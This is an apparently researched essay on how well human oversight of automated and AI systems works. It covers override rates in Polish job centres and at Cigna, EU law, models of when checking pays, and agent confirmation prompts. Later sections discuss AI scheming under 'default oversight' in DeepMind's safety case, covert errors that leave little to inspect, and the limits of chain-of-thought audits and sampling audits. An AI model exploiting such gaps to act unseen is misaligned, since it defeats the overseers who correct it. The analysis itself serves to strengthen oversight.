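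The researchers then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to evidence, and a checklist of the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged finished answers, two thirds of which were wrong. They judged the wrong answers properly in 9 of 23 cases with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the summary and 15 of 23 with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, so the checklist may have had the best results because its tasks were easier.

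The explanations people gave for their misses are more informative. People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. The reverse happened in the fly laboratory, where a good number concealed a bad method. A reviewer who checks only the result or only the method can miss the fault.

In the last study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this redesign with the original display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracies and average ratings.

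| | Original trace | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% with the old display to 77% with the new one, entirely because people raised two fewer false alarms. They caught the same number of wrong answers with both displays. With the new display they caught them faster, which is useful to someone with many logs to read, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right.

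The green ticks on the checklist may explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account in the trace, so it showed a tick even for requirements the agent wrongly claimed to have met. With so few participants, all these differences are uncertain, and the difference in confidence is barely distinguishable from chance.

The people who caught 13 of 24 also had the record in front of them and no other job to do. They could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake. Neither this experiment nor the laboratory fieldwork measured how often people open an agent's log without being asked.

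## The power to override automated decisions

An overseer can learn from a log what went wrong, but needs the power to override to change the result. Overriding an automated decision means rejecting or replacing it, usually before it takes effect. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) uses a similar definition of human intervention, in which the person must have the competence and authority to change the output. The best-documented cases come from public offices and insurers, where clerks and doctors oversee decisions about other people.

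Some people who appear to oversee an automated system have no power to override its decisions. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group couldn't change how the algorithm was applied, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

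Other overseers have the authority but lack the knowledge to use it. On Boeing's 737 MAX, an automated system sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. EDPS reports that pilots hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies because their training was inadequate and the system was opaque. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

Even an overseer with authority and knowledge may hold back for fear of blame. If she overrides a recommendation that proves correct, the mistake is plainly hers, whereas she can blame the system if she accepts one that proves wrong.

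### What a low override rate can show

The override rate is the share of automated decisions that overseers change. As with the approval rates of coding agents, the figure alone can't separate an accurate system from an inattentive overseer. A separate estimate of how often the system is wrong helps, because overseers can't correct more errors than the number of decisions they change:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

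Suppose a clerk handles 1,000 automated decisions and changes 10 of them. If the system made 5 errors, she may have caught them all. If it made 100, she caught at most 10%. The share could be lower, since some of her changes may have replaced a good decision with a bad one.

Researchers can control the error rate by planting errors. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. Without such a test, outsiders must rely on other signs, such as how long overseers spend on each case and what they say about their work.

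### Clerks in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three "profiles" that determined what help they could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person, and the software converted the answers to 24 questions into a score. The second profile received most of the resources. Job centres had little to offer people in the third profile, which held about 30% of the unemployed and included people with chronic illnesses, disabilities or addictions.

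Officially, the profile was only advice, and the clerk had the final say. But early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that clerks overrode it in just under 1% of cases. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts the share of corrected profiles below 4%. If the algorithm put 10% of people in the wrong profile, clerks corrected at most 10% of those errors by the first figure and at most 40% by the second.

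Nobody knows the real error rate, partly because it is unclear what a correct profile would have been. The law required job centres to match help to each person's needs. An internal ministry report shows that officials instead tuned the formula to a quota of about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. Clerks therefore had no sound standard for judging whether a profile was right.

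The clerks' own reasons for accepting profiles suggest that many weren't looking closely. AlgorithmWatch reports that most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. This fear was reasonable because the software recorded each change and asked the clerk to type in a justification, as *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes. Accepting the profile required no explanation. A rule like this can discourage favouritism, but it also makes agreeing with the computer easier and safer.

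These pressures came from the workplace, so automation bias is at most part of the explanation. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) criticises earlier research for focusing on individuals' cognitive limits, and finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology shaped the Polish clerks' oversight.

The override rate also missed some of the clerks' influence. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that clerks sometimes changed the result by choosing what to enter. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 possible answers. A clerk who had learned which answers led to which profile could pick one that produced the profile she wanted, and the software would record that she had agreed with it. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* describes some clerks who adjusted profiles to suit the jobseeker, others who used the profile as one part of a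 broader assessment, and many who treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker. Two offices with the same 1% override rate could therefore differ greatly in how much judgement their clerks used.

The labour ministry kept the scoring secret, arguing that unemployed people would manipulate their answers if they knew it. Some did so after a court ordered the ministry to disclose it. But the government's own evaluation found that 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on the narrower ground that parliament, not the minister, should have specified which personal data the system could use. The government then abolished it.

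### Doctors at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PXDX to compare each claim with a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. The system flags claims that don't match. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors signed denials of the flagged claims in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50. Internal documents showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

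At that pace, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and require hiring many more doctors.

The override rate can't be calculated from the documents, because they include the number of denials but not the number of flagged claims that doctors decided to pay. The time per case is better evidence. No doctor can weigh a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so the power to override was missing in practice, and calling it unused would wrongly blame the doctors. More conscientious doctors could not have fixed this without access to the files and more time.

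Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. It declined to give further details and did not answer detailed questions about the number of denials. In a later California lawsuit, described by The Hospitalist, two Cigna health plan members alleged that the company had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require.

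The speed of the reviews doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Muney said the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, which may be true of many of them but was not true of at least one. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

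Both PXDX and the Polish algorithm followed fairly simple rules and did not learn from data. A modern AI system would probably be harder for a clerk or doctor to contradict, since its reasons are harder to inspect, but the shortage of time and the fear of supervisors would remain.

### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act applies mainly to providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

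The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but need not ensure that they do. A provider might meet this duty with a warning and some training material, even if overseers go on accepting nearly every automated decision. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* overstates the duty by describing it as a requirement that overseers stay alert to the bias.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A job centre that gave its clerks no time to consider a profile would struggle to show that it had supported them. But the Act sets no minimum time per case and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

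In general, the Act requires that people be able to override a system but does not specify how often they must examine its output. An exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before a deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

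Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

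The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person who approves everything. Regulators don't accept token review. According to the World Economic Forum article, the reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (AP, 2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, is meant to help organisations judge when a person's involvement meets this standard.

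The EU's Court of Justice closed part of the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA reported a low score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to applicants with low scores.

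That finding is in effect an override rate. Because of the judgment, a claimant can now present a 1% override rate as evidence that the system makes the decisions, even if the organisation presents it as proof that the system is accurate. It is less clear how the judgment applies when the same organisation produces the score and makes the final decision, as in the Polish job centres.

The GDPR's rules already apply, but Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act have the same delay as its logging duties, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The table uses the dates in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its researchers updated in October 2026.

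| Rule | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limit decisions made solely by automated means | Applies, since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Support staff in learning about AI | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Build high-risk systems that people can oversee | Starts on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
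| AI Act, Article 26 | Assign competent overseers with authority and support | Same dates as Article 14 |

The December 2027 date applies to AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The same amendment softened Article 4, which had required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Organisations now only have to take measures to support its development.

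A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. By October 2026 only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament briefing. Companies therefore still have no official benchmark for effective oversight.

### Whether oversight rules make things worse

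Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. He surveyed 41 documents from around the world, of which 23 were proposed or enacted legislation and the rest were policy guidance or materials on two disputed American risk-assessment tools. His first objection is that the documents assume people can oversee algorithms, while most of the research suggests that they can't do so reliably. His second is that requiring an overseer who can't catch errors gives governments a false sense of security and makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm.

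A survey of policy documents can show the assumptions behind them, but not how many agencies would have abandoned a bad algorithm if they had been unable to promise human oversight. At least one court ruling clearly used the reasoning that worries Green. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep consulting COMPAS, a risk score whose formula was a trade secret, when sentencing, partly because judges remained free to disagree with it.

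The Polish case also supports Green's point that checking decisions one at a time can't repair a system whose design is wrong. When the ministry changed its quotas in 2015 to put 70% of people in the second profile instead of 60%, it estimated in its own documents that the change would affect the profiles of more than 10% of the unemployed. The clerks corrected fewer than 4%. They had no power to override the most important decisions, which were about the formula.

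Green also argues that oversight rules let agencies and vendors shift the blame for an algorithm's harms onto low-level staff. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator takes the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

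The Polish clerks fit this description well. They had a few minutes to decide, couldn't see the formula, and might later have to explain to a supervisor why they had changed a profile, yet the ministry could truthfully say that the final decision was theirs. The description fits Cigna's doctors less well, because although the company designed the process and tracked how many cases each doctor cleared, a physician who signs tens of thousands of medical denials without opening a file has some responsibility for doing so.

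Green wants governments to keep human oversight rather than let algorithms decide alone. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could then use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Much of the scrutiny would happen while someone can still reject the whole system, but this would not help a person whom an approved system later treats wrongly.

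Oversight laws are easiest to defend as protection for the person affected by a decision. Even if officials rarely override the computer unprompted, a right to contest the decision lets that person make someone review it. The person affected knows the facts of the case and cares about the result, which may not be true of the clerk or doctor. Van Terheyden's claim was read properly only because he could take it to someone outside Cigna who had both his medical record and the authority to reverse the decision. The Polish jobseekers had no right to learn how the algorithm had scored them, to challenge its decision or to demand human intervention, although many complained through ordinary administrative law.

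The laws can also make an institution answer for its overseers. Because Article 26 places its duty on the deployer, a regulator will be able to ask whether a clerk had enough time and authority, and to hold the organisation responsible if the clerk didn't. This partly meets Elish's concern, and would do so more fully if deployers also had to show that their overseers catch errors. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works, and warns that oversight without it could leave the people affected worse off.

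A right to contest decisions protects few people if most never use it. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, people would appeal about 15,000 of the 300,000 denials, and the other 285,000 would stand without a doctor having opened the file.

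## Why people stop checking, and when they are right to

People are sometimes right not to check an AI system's work, because checking takes effort, most outputs are right, and a check can miss the error anyway. Similarly, a patient may sensibly pay a small bill rather than spend hours appealing an insurance denial. But people also leave links unopened and logs unread for reasons that have little to do with whether a check is worth making.

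### When a check is worth making

A person gains from checking when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds and fixes it, L is the loss the person bears if the error stands, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that an AI system is wrong 0.5% of the time, that a check catches half of its errors, and that each check costs 1. Any unit will do if L uses the same one.

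| Loss from an error | Share the checker bears | Checker's expected gain | Checker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | All | 0.5 | Skip |
| 20,000 | All | 50 | Check |
| 20,000 | 1% | 0.5 | Skip |

The break-even loss is 400. In the last row, the checker is right to skip if only their own interests count, but each skipped check causes other people an average loss of 49.5.

A catch rate of one half may be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors, from 29% of the smallest to 55% of the largest. If d is 25%, the break-even loss doubles to 800, so people are right to skip the check in more cases.

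People also find it hard to judge L from experience, because it is an average and rare disasters can make up most of it. Suppose that 99 errors in 100 do no harm and the hundredth causes a loss of 2,000,000. The average loss is 20,000, so checking is well worth it. But someone who has let 50 errors through has a 60% chance of having seen no harm from any of them.

### How long to look

People also decide how thoroughly to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who searches an AI-written draft for a single error. If there is one, finding it takes five minutes on average. Repairing it then costs 10 minutes, while an error that escapes costs somebody 600 minutes later on. The first minute of searching finds an existing error about one time in five and saves 590 minutes when it does. Checking therefore pays only if the system's error rate is above

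5 ÷ (600 − 10) ≈ 0.85%

Above that rate, the worker should keep looking until the chance that the draft still contains an error falls to 0.85%. This takes about 4 minutes if the system makes an error in 2% of drafts and about 18 minutes if it makes one in 30%. Either way, 0.85% of the finished drafts contain an error. In this model, a better AI system saves time without improving the finished work, until errors are so rare that checking is not worth the time.

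Trusting the system too much can waste more time than trusting it too little. If the system errs often, a worker who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are spends about 12 minutes less on each draft but loses about 33 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who believes errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only 7 minutes.

Lijo reports no new data on people, but tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When the reviewer was told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate.

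### Evidence that people weigh the costs

Experiments from before chatbots were in wide use suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 online participants. Each person had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was wrong one time in five. The researchers measured how often people accepted a wrong suggestion.

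When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted wrong ones more often on medium mazes than on easy ones, where checking took little effort. On the hardest mazes, highlighting the system's proposed path helped because people could see where it went through a wall. A written list of the same steps ("left, up, right") was harder to follow and made no detectable difference. Fifteen people saw a version in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. Raising the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

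These results fit the cost-benefit test well, though highlighting the path did not detectably help on medium mazes, where the researchers had expected it to. The participants had practised with the system and received feedback, so they knew it was often wrong. People who oversee real AI systems seldom know the error rate, which may be far below one in five. The experiments show that people respond to effort and reward when errors are common, but they do not show that people judge rare risks well.

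### When somebody else bears the loss

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker and an institution with different stakes. In its main example, succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the institution bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. An unbiased worker with accurate beliefs about the AI system can therefore check less than the institution would like.

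In the model, a slight difference in checking skill can determine whether a worker verifies the system's output or hands over the task and never looks at the result. People who are poor at checking have the least to gain from it, so they are the most likely to stop. If an institution gives everyone the same AI tool, some people's work may improve while others' gets worse.

Companies do not necessarily spend too little on checking. In the economic model of *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), a small coordinated cut in verification can raise welfare if firms face no common risk. If they do face one, welfare rises when firms move a little spending from AI capacity to verification. A common risk seems the more realistic assumption, since many firms rely on the same few AI models.

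Checking may also become more expensive relative to the work itself. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that cheaper computing keeps reducing the cost of automating a task, while scarce experts and slow feedback keep checking expensive. For some tasks, checking would then no longer be worth the money, even though people could still do it.

### Habit and past success

The cost-benefit test depends on people estimating the risk sensibly and looking equally hard each time. Habituation undermines the second assumption. Someone answering the fortieth similar prompt probably isn't weighing anything, and may treat a request to delete a database like the previous 39, whereas someone weighing the risk would look harder. Mitchell and colleagues attribute approval fatigue to repetition, but they review earlier work and add no measurements. The best evidence of habituation with AI agents is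 still the decline in refusals among Anthropic's paid testers, which has other possible explanations.

Complacency after repeated success is harder to tell apart from good sense. A student who has checked 50 of a chatbot's answers and found no errors has some evidence that it is reliable, but less than she might think. At 95% confidence, the error rate could still be as high as 5.8%. To show that the rate is below the 0.85% threshold in Lijo's example, she would need 352 clean checks in a row on the same kind of question.

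Once she stops checking, she stops learning about the error rate. The rate could rise without her noticing if the company changes the model or she moves on to harder questions. An occasional check can therefore be worthwhile even when it fails the test on its own, because she can use it to judge whether it is still reasonable to skip the others.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

The test also treats the catch rate as fixed, but research on visual search suggests that it falls as errors become rarer. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have also found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners.

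*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It measured sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from other objects, separately from the criterion, which is how much evidence they require before reporting a target. The rarity of targets had no reliable effect on sensitivity but shifted the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations, making people much more inclined to say that nothing was there. Neither professional experience nor time limits significantly changed the shift. The true average may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

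Higher stakes help people find rare targets, but perhaps not enough to make up for the rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards improved people's detection of rare targets, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They analysed 60 people looking for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Caruso and colleagues that sensitivity doesn't change, since a distracted person would presumably be worse at telling a T from an L. It is too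 early to say that boredom is the main cause, because this was a single online experiment that relied on people's own reports.

Adding reviewers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students labelled images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. If each of seven people has a 51.1% chance of missing a cancerous cell, and they err independently, a majority will miss it about 52.4% of the time. Letting any one of them flag the cell would catch far more, but would also raise more false alarms.

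Checking a contract or a program differs from finding a T among Ls, so the effect may be weaker or stronger for AI output. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the criterion when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, but overseers rarely get such quick feedback. The research is still a reason to distrust catch rates from experiments with many errors, such as those by Kim and colleagues, Warren and colleagues, and Dissanayake and colleagues, in which at least a third of the items were faulty. People might well catch a smaller share of the errors from a system that is wrong once in 200 answers.

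An accurate system is still safer overall. At Wolfe's miss rates, people would miss 35 targets in 1,000 displays if 500 had targets, but only three if 10 did. So a fall in the catch rate doesn't by itself show that more errors are getting through.

### Polished work and busy people

Polished output may also discourage checking. For Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), a model classified what users did in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. About 12% of the conversations produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

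| What the user did | All conversations | With an artifact | Without an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked important facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned the reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Noticed missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |

The drop in fact-checking is only 3.7 percentage points, but that is 40% of the 9.2% base rate. It is also surprising, because users were more likely to refine Claude's work over several attempts when there was an artifact, and those who did so were generally much more likely to question its reasoning.

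Anthropic suggests that people may treat work that looks finished as finished, but gives two other explanations. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface. Anthropic also cannot see checks made outside the chat, so someone who tests a program on their own computer would count as not having checked it. This would affect artifacts most, because they include programs that people can run. The evidence would be stronger if some users had received the same content in plain form and others in polished form. Park and colleagues made that kind of comparison with hedged and confident wording, so their experiment is better evidence that presentation matters.

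Time pressure is partly a legitimate reason to skip a check, since a busy person gives up more by spending an extra minute on it. But Huang and colleagues cite research finding that people tend to rely more on AI advice when tasks are hard, even if the AI system is less accurate on those tasks, and that they scrutinize it less as complexity and time pressure increase. A higher error rate should lead to more checking, unless the time and effort a check takes rise even faster. That may happen on hard tasks, and skipping checks would then serve people's own interests even where errors are most common.

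### Losing the skill to check

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who stops writing code may gradually get worse at spotting flaws in an agent's code. People who learn a job with AI help may never acquire that ability.

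This could make skipping checks self-reinforcing. As a person's catch rate falls, each check becomes less valuable, so it makes sense to check less, which leaves even less practice. The cost-benefit test counts only the errors that a check might catch today, so it can reject checks that would be worth making as practice.

The evidence that people who oversee AI agents get worse at catching errors is suggestive at best. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and interviews in which developers seemed "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review. Neither measures whether people catch fewer errors after months of using AI.

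Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions, and following its plan as it runs is much more demanding. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents is hard, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it as they keep using them. To show that, researchers would have to test the same overseers at intervals over a long period to see whether they catch deliberately planted errors.

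### Experienced users who approve less and interrupt more

Giving up one kind of check can be part of a better way of overseeing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how use of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

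Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder interprets this less favorably, writing in a subheading of *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

A rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns could overstate how much more closely people are watching. A new user who dislikes what the agent is about to do can refuse it at a prompt, while someone who has switched the prompts off can only interrupt. Interruptions would then rise even if people objected as often as before. Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks. With invented figures of 10 actions per turn for new users and 30 for experienced users, interruptions would fall from one in 200 actions to about one in 333.

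In a sample of 500,000 interruptions of Claude, 32% were users providing missing technical context or corrections, which suggests they were following the work. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had already received enough help. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, and that Claude Code's default settings at the time steered new users towards manual approval. People who had a bad experience early may also have left before reaching 750 sessions.

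The figures are good evidence that experienced users haven't simply stopped paying attention, but they don't measure whether these users catch more harmful actions. The strategy suits software especially well because people can test code before releasing it. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower or take a different form in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

Monitoring works best when people can undo the agent's mistakes. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions on its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For most other actions, someone who notices a problem ten minutes later can still limit the loss. But an interruption can come too late for an irreversible action, so people who rely on interruptions also need a way to block such actions beforehand.

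## The argument from human oversight, premise by premise

Experienced Claude Code users let the agent work without approval partly because they can interrupt it. Developers and lawmakers reason in much the same way about AI systems in general: a system is safe enough to use because a person can check it. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Serious errors show up in something a person can inspect.
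2. The person has the means to inspect it.
3. They use those means when it matters.
4. Using them reveals the error.
5. They can then stop the harm in time.

If all this is true, oversight keeps the risk acceptable.

People can make this argument without claiming that oversight catches everything. Gaube and colleagues, for example, treat oversight as one layer in a larger system of risk management because it can't address every risk. But each premise has to hold very often, since an error gets through if any of them fails. If each of the five holds in 90% of the cases where the earlier ones held, people stop only 59% of serious errors (0.9⁵ = 0.59). To stop 90%, each would have to hold about 98% of the time.

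### Who relies on the argument

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by reading the screen and moving a cursor. OpenAI's safety document, the *Operator System Card* (2025), describes a test on 100 tasks of the kind people might give it. Without safeguards, the agent made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse, and the other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, such as emailing the wrong person and misdating a reminder to take medication.

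OpenAI's main remedy was to have Operator ask for confirmation before actions like buying a product or sending an email, so the user could stop a mistake before it did any damage. OpenAI says that confirmations reduced the risk by approximately 90%. As evidence, it reports that on 607 risky tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

That 92% measures the agent's behaviour and leaves out the user's. If Operator always asked and the user always clicked yes, it would score 100% and prevent nothing. Let *a* be the share of mistaken actions on which the agent asks, and *c* the share of those that the user catches:

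risk reduction = *a* × *c*

With *a* at 92%, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they are asked about to achieve a 90% reduction. If they caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands, the reduction would be 12.5%, and serious mistakes would fall from five to about 4.4 per 100 tasks. Operator's users probably did better, because the name on an email is easier to judge than a shell command, but OpenAI doesn't give their catch rate.

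OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) applies the same reasoning to Operator's successor. The agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, and every time before completing a financial transaction. OpenAI notes that users can then review the agent's actions and correct mistakes, but again doesn't report how often they do.

Reliance on people is common outside OpenAI too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. In European law, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human oversight aims to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", especially risks that remain after a provider has met the AI Act's other requirements. The article's requirement, though, is that overseers be "enabled" to monitor, override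 and stop the system.

Google DeepMind used a version of the argument in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One step was that people under "default oversight" can't cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most capable humans to cause it.

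*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers found DeepMind had asserted this step without demonstrating it. DeepMind had not specified who reviews the AI system's work, who can approve it, or how quickly anyone can intervene. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The update went through the company's ordinary controls, so it caused this damage without any stealth.

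In each of these cases, the evidence supports the second premise, that a person has the means to check. A confirmation prompt or a stop button is not evidence for the other four. Green's warning that oversight rules create a false sense of security applies most clearly when a developer counts the prompt itself as a reduction in risk.

### Errors that leave little to inspect

The premise that serious errors are visible holds for only some errors. Anyone who knew the right date could have spotted Operator's misdated reminder on the screen. But a build command that will secretly copy a developer's login key looks the same as one that won't. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that testing before release can't cover every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. They conclude that people have to supervise agents while the agents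 are running.

That helps only if something in the run reveals the error. The displayed chain of thought may not be enough, since OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra stresses the need for auditing techniques "beyond examining the model's chain of thought". If OpenAI's own auditors need more than the model's reasoning to find misbehaviour, a user with a summary of that reasoning is in a weaker position.

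### Whether rare checks are enough

Most of the evidence about links, prompts and logs bears on the third premise, that people use the means they have when it matters. Low use rates seem to refute that premise, but a defender can reply that a few checks are often enough.

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices and pays twice whenever an invoice has an unusual layout. An auditor examines a random 1% of payments. If the fault occurs 300 times, the chance that the auditor draws at least one of the double payments is

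1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A very low use rate can expose a repeated fault. If an auditor checks a random 1% of an AI agent's actions, an average of 99 double payments go through before the auditor checks one, which is tolerable if the company can recover the money. But if the agent does one irreversible thing, such as deleting the only copy of the accounts, the auditor has a 99% chance of missing it.

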